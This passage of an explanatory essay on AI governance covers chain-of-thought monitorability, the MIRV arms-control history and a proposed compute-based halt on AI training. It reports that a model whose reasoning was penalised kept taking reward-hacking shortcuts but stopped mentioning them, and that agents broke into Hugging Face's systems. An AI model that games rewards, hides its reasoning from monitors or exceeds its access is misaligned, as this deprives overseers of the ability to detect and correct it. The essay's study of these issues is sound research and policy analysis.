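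The paper recommended that developers create standard tests of readability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and risks), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It suggested that a company might go back to an earlier version of a model that became harder to read during training. A company considering a latent architecture should weigh the loss of readability, and explain its decision if it released the model. But the paper did not call for a ban. It said that grading the reasoning might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of readability, and warned that firm promises to preserve chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods.

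### What happened when developers graded the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would therefore have thought the penalty was working.

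Together these figures suggest that silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anca Dragan was also an author of the 2025 paper.

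OpenAI also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of readability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. A small amount of grading may do little harm, but nobody knows how much would be harmful. These accidents would also complicate an agreement not to grade reasoning, because a company that meant to comply could break it without noticing.

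### What developers had measured and promised by late 2026

Developers did much of what the 2025 paper recommended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data so that other companies could use them. The main score, defined in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is

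(share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent behaviour that it correctly passes).

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of bad behaviour and passes 90 per cent of innocent behaviour scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero because it passes no innocent behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a check that takes less work, in which an ordinary language model grades whether people could follow the reasoning and whether any of it is missing. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), a European code of practice makes readability part of developers' reports to the EU's AI Office.

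The results became more worrying during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' weakness as a safeguard, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. By September this was much less true of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected the figures from its system card in *Astra is hard to monitor*. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the models managed to follow instructions about how to write it this often:

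| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI also tested what Astra could do without writing anything down. It could solve maths problems that would take a person about half an hour. Mowshowitz would have expected five to nine minutes, given its general ability. AISI cautioned that its half-hour estimate might be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Tomek Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI, said that monitors that also see the model's actions still worked reliably.

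Astra was not an isolated case. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the 2025 paper and called reading the chain of thought his company's "primary bet" for checking how its training turns out. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

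In September, a public dispute began over whether any leading model reasoned in latent form. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used recurrent depth, and several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Pachocki answered within hours that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example of the 1,000-step problem, doubling the depth reduces the number of written results from nine to four, so the model would still need text for long reasoning. Some of the critics said they were relieved. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a large unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, but that it had not come yet.

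The companies' commitments were mostly separate and loosely worded. Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has tried to avoid grading the reasoning, and it hid the text from users so that nobody would press the company to make it look better. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gave no figure for the limit. Google had a policy against penalising reasoning. Anthropic said that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development in general. Korbak said he would love the companies to commit jointly never to train an unmonitorable model.

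### How much the text reveals

An agreement to keep reasoning readable is of little use if the text does not show what drives the model. In earlier experiments, models often left out things that influenced their answers. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and add that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing out any reasoning.

They reply that the text can be useful without being complete. If a harmful plan is too long for the model to carry out in its internal numbers, some of the plan should appear in writing. But some harmful acts need no long plan, and the argument covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without text. If AISI's half-hour estimate is right, the argument already covers noticeably fewer tasks than it did in 2025.

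OpenAI's staff disagreed about what to conclude. Joshua Achiam argued that chains of thought were always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop and that any strategy depending on them will eventually fail. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it still works and nothing can replace it. Some researchers hope to replace chain-of-thought monitoring by reading the model's internal numbers directly. One OpenAI employee predicted that within a year such methods would outperform reading the text, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted they would be strong by then.

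Shavit's position has some practical support. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (discussed in *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter, 2026). Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. To be valuable there, the text had to give investigators more information than the record of actions did, but it did not have to reveal every cause of the agents' behaviour.

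Developers may also be able to win back some of what they have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Information theory supplies a measure of this:

information from the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it.

Someone who has seen only the user's request might think a model is equally likely to take a shortcut or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning raises the probability of a shortcut to 90 per cent, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The method does not reward the model for satisfying a monitor, which matters because Google's accident shows what such a reward can do. It improved readability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative.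 But *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would last through further training or hold up in a model that tries to avoid detection.

### If a rival drops it

An AI company has a selfish reason to keep reasoning readable that it does not have for giving up agents, because it wants to know what its own products are doing. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and Mowshowitz doubts that many customers would use a powerful system that nobody could check.

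The effect of a rival's choice can be put in a simple inequality. A company does better by keeping readable reasoning as long as

M > G + kC,

where M is what readability is worth to the company, G is what it would gain in performance by switching to latent reasoning, k is the number of rivals that have already switched, and C is the business it loses to each of them.

If M = 10, G = 7 and C = 1, a company keeps readable reasoning when one or two rivals have switched, but switches once four have. At the start, when k is zero, an agreement only requires companies to do what already suits them. Once four rivals have switched, each further company would need an incentive of at least 1 to keep readable reasoning. If latent methods also improved until G reached 11, that incentive would have to be at least 5, and a company would want to switch even if no rival had.

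So an agreement would become harder once a rival gained from dropping readable reasoning, and possibly earlier, as researchers improve the alternative. Companies would also switch too early for everyone else's good, because M doesn't include the value of readability to the people an agent might harm. The commercial pressure that keeps companies building agents would also push them to switch sooner.

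Companies can act on mistaken beliefs about their rivals. Pachocki said he answered the reports about Astra to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If other companies had wrongly believed that OpenAI had already switched, some might have switched too. Outsiders could not check, because OpenAI does not publish its architecture. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, argued for laws that give independent experts access to such decisions and let them report to governments and the public.

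Going back to text would also be expensive. The researcher Alex Mallen expects that teams of agents with extensive latent reasoning might communicate in internal numbers too, because it is more efficient. A company would then have to retrain the agents and rebuild the systems they use to work together.

An agreement made now could cap depth, the number of successive steps a model can perform before it must write something down. Auditors with access to the architecture could calculate that number, and according to Pachocki, the depth of OpenAI's models is still close to GPT-4's. A cap somewhat above the present level would therefore require companies to give up little today.

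It might not keep reasoning readable, though. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to greater ability rather than its architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when their first stage of training makes them better at predicting text, and every developer is trying to improve that prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this link. Mowshowitz thinks ability explains only part of the decline, because Astra fell further than the earlier trend would suggest. He hopes OpenAI is wrong, since a mistake in training would be easier to fix.

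The alternative is to agree on a minimum score in tests of readability, which would cover readability lost through ordinary improvements as well as through latent reasoning. But if scores keep falling as models improve, a company would have to hold back its best model whenever it failed the test, and the rule would begin to work like a limit on progress itself. Companies would then give up more with each generation of models by following the rule, even if nobody adopted latent reasoning. Better training for readability could slow or reverse the decline in scores, so the companies have a reason to fund that research before they negotiate the minimum.

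## Multiple-warhead missiles: a ban that testing made harder to verify

Over several generations of models, developers have been losing the ability to read AI reasoning. In 1968, American officials considering a ban on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) expected to lose the ability to verify it more suddenly. MIRVs let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. Before either side tested them, satellites and radar could check a ban from a distance. After successful tests, inspectors would have to look inside the other side's missiles, and the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors.

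### Why MIRVs seemed to reward striking first

Suppose two countries each keep 1,000 missiles in underground silos, with one warhead per missile, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it hits. A country that fires 100 missiles destroys about 80, so it uses up more than it destroys. If every missile has three warheads, the same 100 missiles can destroy about 240 silos, which hold 720 warheads. In general, an attacker destroys more missiles than it fires when

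m × p > 1,

where m is the number of warheads per missile and p is the chance that each destroys its target. Single-warhead missiles never meet this condition, because p cannot be more than 1. With accurate MIRVs, each government would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, if only for fear that the other would. Submarines at sea would survive and could still retaliate, but few planners wanted to rely on that alone.

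The United States had other reasons to want MIRVs. President Lyndon Johnson approved their development in January 1965 as a hedge against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. MIRVs could overwhelm such a system, and the Soviet Union was soon building one around Moscow. MIRVs were also cheap. The United States had stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles, but MIRVs would let it double or triple the warheads at existing sites, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016).

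### What satellites and radar could check

No military would rely on MIRVs without testing them, and the tests were hard to hide because the missile flies thousands of kilometres and the stage that carries the warheads changes course between releases. Once the design worked, a ban was harder to verify, because a missile with three warheads looks much the same from outside as a missile with one.

In the summer of 1968, shortly before the first American tests, an assistant secretary of defense warned in a memo, *MIRV Testing*, that after the tests a ban would work only with "very intrusive" inspections at the missile sites. The memo suggested postponing full flight tests until the end of the year. The delay would cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million and the Navy nothing, and both services could still deploy on schedule. An official in the Pentagon's research office objected that the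 United States could negotiate from a stronger position after the tests.

In *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban* (July 1969), the State Department analyst Frank Perez advised Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, that a test ban would have to cover every kind of multiple or manoeuvring warhead and the devices that release them. Space launches were a possible loophole, because a rocket that puts several payloads into orbit could help engineers develop a release device. The two sides could make compliance easier to check by announcing tests in advance, using agreed test ranges and continuing to transmit data from missiles in flight.

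The military doubted that this would be enough. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the United States could detect ordinary full-range tests but worried that the Soviet Union might test MIRVs another way, such as on shorter-range missiles.

Even imperfect detection works well against a long series of tests. If a country needed ten secret tests and each had a 50 per cent chance of being detected, it would have about one chance in a thousand of hiding them all. Inspecting deployed missiles is much less efficient. If 100 of a country's 1,000 missiles secretly carried MIRVs, inspectors who opened ten at random would miss all of them about 35 per cent of the time. To cut that to 1 per cent, they would have to open about 44.

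### From the first test to SALT I

The United States went ahead with its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Johnson hoped to start arms talks that autumn, and the diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that Johnson would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABM systems. But Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia a few days after the test, and the talks did not take place.

By June 1969, five months into Nixon's presidency, the United States had made seven test flights and scheduled 21 more for the following year. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed "Stop Where We Are", a freeze by both sides on missile launchers, MIRVs and ABM systems. Nixon called the plan "a gimmick" at a National Security Council meeting that month, but also asked why the United States should not stop testing for a year. Wheeler answered that the military was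 not yet satisfied with its MIRVs and would have to stay with single warheads if testing stopped.

In *The SWWA Proposal*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said a pause by both sides during the talks could be useful, because it would keep a later ban possible while the United States found out what Moscow wanted. In August, Wheeler (1969) argued against a pause in *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems*, noting that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961 and carried out 113 tests within a year. Wheeler added that Moscow would be very suspicious of an American offer to stop if it believed the United States had already proved the technology, an objection that grew stronger with each successful American flight.

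The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Nixon did not let Smith's delegation raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970) that by March 1970 the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence. He still wanted a ban and thought satellites and radar could verify an end to testing, but he warned that the Soviet Union might refuse an agreement that stopped it from catching up.

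In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. It did not bind Nixon. That month, at the next round of talks in Vienna, the two governments put forward proposals that could not be combined:

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
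| Soviet Union | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American proposal would have stopped Soviet tests when the United States had nearly finished its own, while letting American factories keep making MIRVs. The Soviet proposal would have kept American MIRVs out of service while Soviet engineers caught up, and neither side could have checked that the other was complying with it.

The United States finished testing that summer and began deploying MIRVs on land-based missiles the same year. On 1 December, John McCloy, who chaired the government's outside advisory committee on arms control, wrote to Nixon that what might be the "last chance" to prevent Soviet deployment was slipping away. His committee suggested a temporary standstill in which the Soviet Union would stop testing and the United States would limit its deployment. It noted that Washington had never offered a test ban without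 on-site inspection. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" about their own proposal and did not seem serious.

McCloy was reacting to new tests of the SS-9, a large Soviet missile, which looked like the start of a MIRV programme. Full Soviet MIRV tests began only in the summer of 1973, and deployment followed in 1974. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already signed the first SALT agreement in May 1972. It capped the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs or warheads, as the Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* explains.

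### Did either government want a ban?

Nixon and Kissinger did not want a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Kieninger's archival history shows that they attached on-site inspection to the American offer because they expected Moscow to reject it. Arms Control Wonk (2009) adds that the United States also asked to inspect Soviet air-defence missiles and wanted early-warning radars dismantled. Kissinger later wrote that the offer would give the administration a "positive public posture" with little practical risk of a ban. Yet the White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to help officials defend the agreement, blamed the failure on Soviet terms.

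The argument about verification was therefore partly an excuse. The Joint Chiefs had real doubts, but McCloy's committee, the State Department and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all thought the United States could safely monitor a ban without inspectors. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that American leaders wanted MIRVs mainly to keep up with Soviet missile production and to aim at more Soviet weapons. The 1972 ABM Treaty removed much of the need to overwhelm Soviet defences by allowing each country only 200 interceptors, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs, which supports Krepon's argument.

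Soviet intentions are harder to establish. Moscow had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was well behind, and wanted to negotiate only after it had caught up. Its Vienna proposal left it free to test. The proposal may have been an opening bid or a sign that the Soviet military wanted MIRVs too. Kieninger calls Nixon's first months a unique opportunity but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's freeze, since Nixon forbade Smith to offer it. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on ABM systems, and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

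In 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he regretted not having thought harder, in Nixon's first two years, about what "a MIRVed world" would mean. Krepon does not believe that thoughtlessness was the problem, and the documents support him. Spiers had predicted in March 1970 that the United States would lead at first, but that the Soviet Union would benefit later because its largest missile could carry seven times as much as the American Minuteman. He warned that the Soviet Union could have 3,300 warheads capable of destroying silos by the end of the decade. In July, Kissinger sent Nixon a forecast so gloomy that an aide wondered why the United States would want a SALT agreement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Nixon called the forecast "a very thoughtful paper" and suggested restricting who could see it.

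Officials predicted the harm while a test ban was still possible, and their superiors chose to accept it, so this was not a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn of the harm too late. Whether it was an avoidable mistake, in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, depends on whether a ban was feasible, and the United States never made the offer that would have settled this. The approaching deadline did not cause the failure and mattered mostly to Smith, McCloy and others who wanted a ban, because it gave them less time to change Nixon's mind.

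### Bargaining after the tests

Once the Soviet Union was about to test its own MIRVs, Kissinger wanted limits. His April 1973 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Nixon three options. The first was to stop all Soviet MIRVs, which would require the United States to halt its own MIRVs and give up Trident, its planned missile submarine. The second was to propose that neither side put MIRVs on its heaviest land-based missiles. The third was to propose that the Soviet Union put none on any land-based missile while the United States kept those it had.

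Kissinger took a version of the last option to Moscow in May, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kieninger reports that Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". By 1974 he was considering whether to trade away Trident or the B-1 bomber. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs for each side, which was more than either had at the time.

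The SALT II treaty of 1979 made such a ceiling checkable with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as having them, whatever was inside. The two countries could then do most of the counting by satellite. But under this rule, a complete ban would have required both countries to scrap or replace every missile of those types.

A ban on land-based MIRVs became possible again when the Cold War ended. In the START I treaty of 1991, Moscow and Washington agreed to let each other's inspectors count the warheads on some of their missiles. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines, which are much harder to destroy in a first strike. Russia ratified it in 2000 on conditions that included keeping the ABM Treaty.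 The United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II the next day, and the ban never took effect. The obstacle was now the old connection between MIRVs and missile defences, rather than on-site inspection.

### A loss of feasibility in one step

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a budget can also go from enough to too little after a single adoption, but only because many earlier adoptions have built up the leader's advantage. The MIRV case involved the same two governments throughout, and a few dozen test flights changed what an agreement between them had to contain. Before the flights, they could have agreed not to test and checked each other's compliance from space. Afterwards, the United States would have had to set aside a working weapon, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust that it had done so or send inspectors.

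The step was gradual. About two years passed between the first American test and the last, and three more before the Soviet Union began full tests of its own. At each point the two sides could disagree about how much the Americans had already learned. Releasing an AI model's weights is more abrupt. Before a release, a government can check whether one company is still keeping the model to itself. Afterwards, it would have to check what everyone with a copy is doing, which is harder, just as it is harder to tell what a data centre's chips are computing than to see the data centre.

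Sudden increases in difficulty like this one can be easier to plan for than gradual ones because they often have a set date. In 1968 the Pentagon knew when the tests would start and what a delay would cost. McCloy's committee later estimated that new weapons to offset the threat from Soviet MIRVs would cost tens of billions of dollars. Assuming the delay cost $10 million and the weapons $20 billion, postponing the tests would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful ban by more than one in 2,000. This calculation leaves out the military advantage of having MIRVs first, which Nixon valued more than the agreement.

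## A halt to large training runs, enforced through computer chips

A large AI training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using this to enforce a halt to progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

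Aguirre would let companies keep building controllable tools, and LawZero wants to replace agents with a system that only predicts. MIRI's agreement would instead stop every route to superintelligence. It would also need more monitoring than either plan, so it depends more on how many chips exist and how much people can do with a few of them.

### What the agreement would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. The main rules concern the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

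| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, adds a ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the later stages in which developers refine an existing model. Anyone planning a run in the middle band would have to show inspectors the code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run.

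These limits are well below the amount of compute companies already use for training. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was cheap for its ability, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

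Under the agreement, anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and form a cluster about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes.

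Governments would also ban some research, mainly work that would make general-purpose AI more capable, much cheaper to train or harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them and protect those who report violations. One precedent they cite is the American law that made nuclear research secret in 1946.

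The United States and China would have to agree on major decisions, and a country would have to give a year's notice before leaving. If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop someone from building superintelligence, members could attack the facility by cyber or military means.

### Why not pause later?

Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop just before that point may stop too late.

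By then, limiting training would no longer be enough. If a model can cause a catastrophe when people run it, governments also have to control its use, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Similarly, after MIRVs were successfully tested, a missile ban needed inspections inside the silos. An AI that could do much of AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it could find more efficient methods to make up for a shortage of chips.

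The authors also expect chips to spread to more owners. They think there are probably no large secret state facilities yet, but governments may build some once they see what superintelligence would mean for their power. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit on computing becomes less effective over time.

These arguments show that the agreement is becoming harder to make, except for the difficulty of predicting danger, which is a reason for caution in any year. The last argument can be checked with fairly simple arithmetic.

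### What sixteen chips can train

Suppose that reaching some level of ability takes C operations today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, it takes

C / gᵗ.

If g is 3, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²², in three years. If g is 20, it will take 10²⁴ / 8,000, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, so half that rate is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach 10²² operations in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴. At today's efficiency, an owner of 16 unmonitored chips would therefore need a long time to break the ban.

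This changes quickly if training gets cheaper. The table uses four rates of decline, which cover most of the range that researchers defend:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time on 16 H100s, three years from now | When 16 H100s could do it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 11 months | After 8 years |
| 3 times | 27 days | After 23 months |
| 10 times | 18 hours | After 11 months |
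| 20 times | 2 hours | After 8 months |

The calculation ignores practical difficulties such as fitting a large model into the memory of a few chips, so the real times would be longer. The coalition would also have more time if the dangerous level were higher. If reaching that level would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, it would be about eight years at the 3-times rate, or three years at the 20-times rate, before sixteen chips could reach it in three months.

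MIRI's plan lets officials lower the limits, but then they would have to monitor more people. To offset three years of threefold annual progress, they would have to cut the limit from 16 H100 chips to about 0.6 of one. An H100 does the work of three to ten ordinary home computers, so anyone with a handful of good home computers would be over the limit. If progress were twentyfold a year, the limit would have to be a small fraction of one home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor computers in people's homes, and think it would be wrong to try.

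They therefore regard the ban on research as essential. If it worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the 16-chip limit could stay where it was. The ban would also guard against sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. Sixteen of today's chips can perform only about an eighth of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so another advance of that size would nearly close the gap.

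The agreement would be weakest against an entirely different method of building AGI. Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like AGI would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could already perform. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would fail if such a method succeeded, and suggest extending the research restrictions to other approaches that start to look promising.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

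The agreement uses a figure of 3 times a year from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. A month after the agreement came out, its lead author, Scher, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a set of ten benchmarks, he tracked the least computing any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median was 16 times a year, and an average weighted towards the scores with better data was nearly 60. After considering other studies, he settled on about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

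If Scher's central guess is right, 16 chips could do the work in three months after eight months of progress rather than 23. MIRI's May 2026 summary still kept the 16-chip limit. The first SALT agreement took two and a half years to negotiate, longer than either estimate, so the limit could be out of date before a treaty came into force.

Scher's method is sensitive to unusual models. His results for individual scores ranged from 2 times a year to 30,000. In one case, Grok 3 reached a score with an unusually large amount of computing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, a difference too large to be a week's progress. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and one other model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then gave a forecast for the following year that implied a 13-fold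 fall, not far from Scher's figure of 20.

The research organisation Epoch AI published a more sceptical review in its newsletter. The writer, who had worked on some of the earlier estimates, gave a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times, but warned that this guess might change from day to day. Most estimates are based on few models, because companies seldom reveal how much computing they use. Some developers also train their models to do well on the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

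Byrnes is more doubtful still. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he argues that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He leaves out the transformer and a later correction to the balance between a model's size and its data. Byrnes says he has no experience of training LLMs, and he wrote the essay quickly. But he checks the estimate against a real example. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches it for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. His rough breakdown is:

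6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering for particular chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9 times a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The figures partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues counted only the text-prediction stage of training. Scher's benchmark scores also reflect later training, which has taught models to reason at length and improved their results a great deal since 2023. But a model that reasons for longer takes more computation to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

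Scher also measures catching up, or how quickly the computing needed for an ability falls after somebody has shown that it is possible. This is often faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can train a smaller model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an early example in which a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's ability with 3 per cent of the computing. Byrnes counts distillation as better data, separate from his figure of 30 per cent a year.

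Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured progress came from new ideas. In experiments that the newsletter describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. As companies trained larger models, the same invention saved them more and more computation, and researchers may have mistaken this for a steady flow of inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends. If it holds for larger runs, capping their size would slow some of the algorithmic progress that could undermine the cap.

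Copying a better model weakens the 16-chip limit just as a clever algorithm does, by reducing the compute that training needs, so Byrnes's 30 per cent is too low a figure to plan with. Scher's 20 times is a reasonable warning about abilities that some model already has when the halt begins. Progress beyond the best existing model would probably be slower, because distillation needs a better model to copy and there would be no new frontier models after a halt. Delaying the halt by a year therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce each existing ability and raises the level of ability that people can reproduce with little compute.

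If most of the savings come from better data, officials enforcing the research ban would have to watch the people who collect, write and filter it as well as those who design algorithms. That group is probably larger than the one Scher and colleagues had in mind, and much of its work is useful for the specialised systems they want to allow.

### Finding the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total sold had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million.

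Even a very successful search would leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. If governments had found 99 per cent of the 20 million, the missing 200,000 could together perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half. If they found the same share of 60 million, 600,000 would be missing. Scher and colleagues make this point against plans to monitor only new chips. The danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however many others are monitored.

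However, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Inspectors could begin with these companies, whose data centres are too large to miss. In this respect the agreement was getting easier to enforce, although the remaining 29 per cent was still equivalent to nearly six million H100s.

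A voluntary pact among the leading developers would cover much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence group and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, which is well under half of the number probably running. Other companies use the rest for things like recommending videos, generating images and running downloadable models. These companies may not want to build superintelligence, but an enforced halt would have to cover their chips too, because the same hardware could train a large model.

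### How long a dangerous model would stay contained

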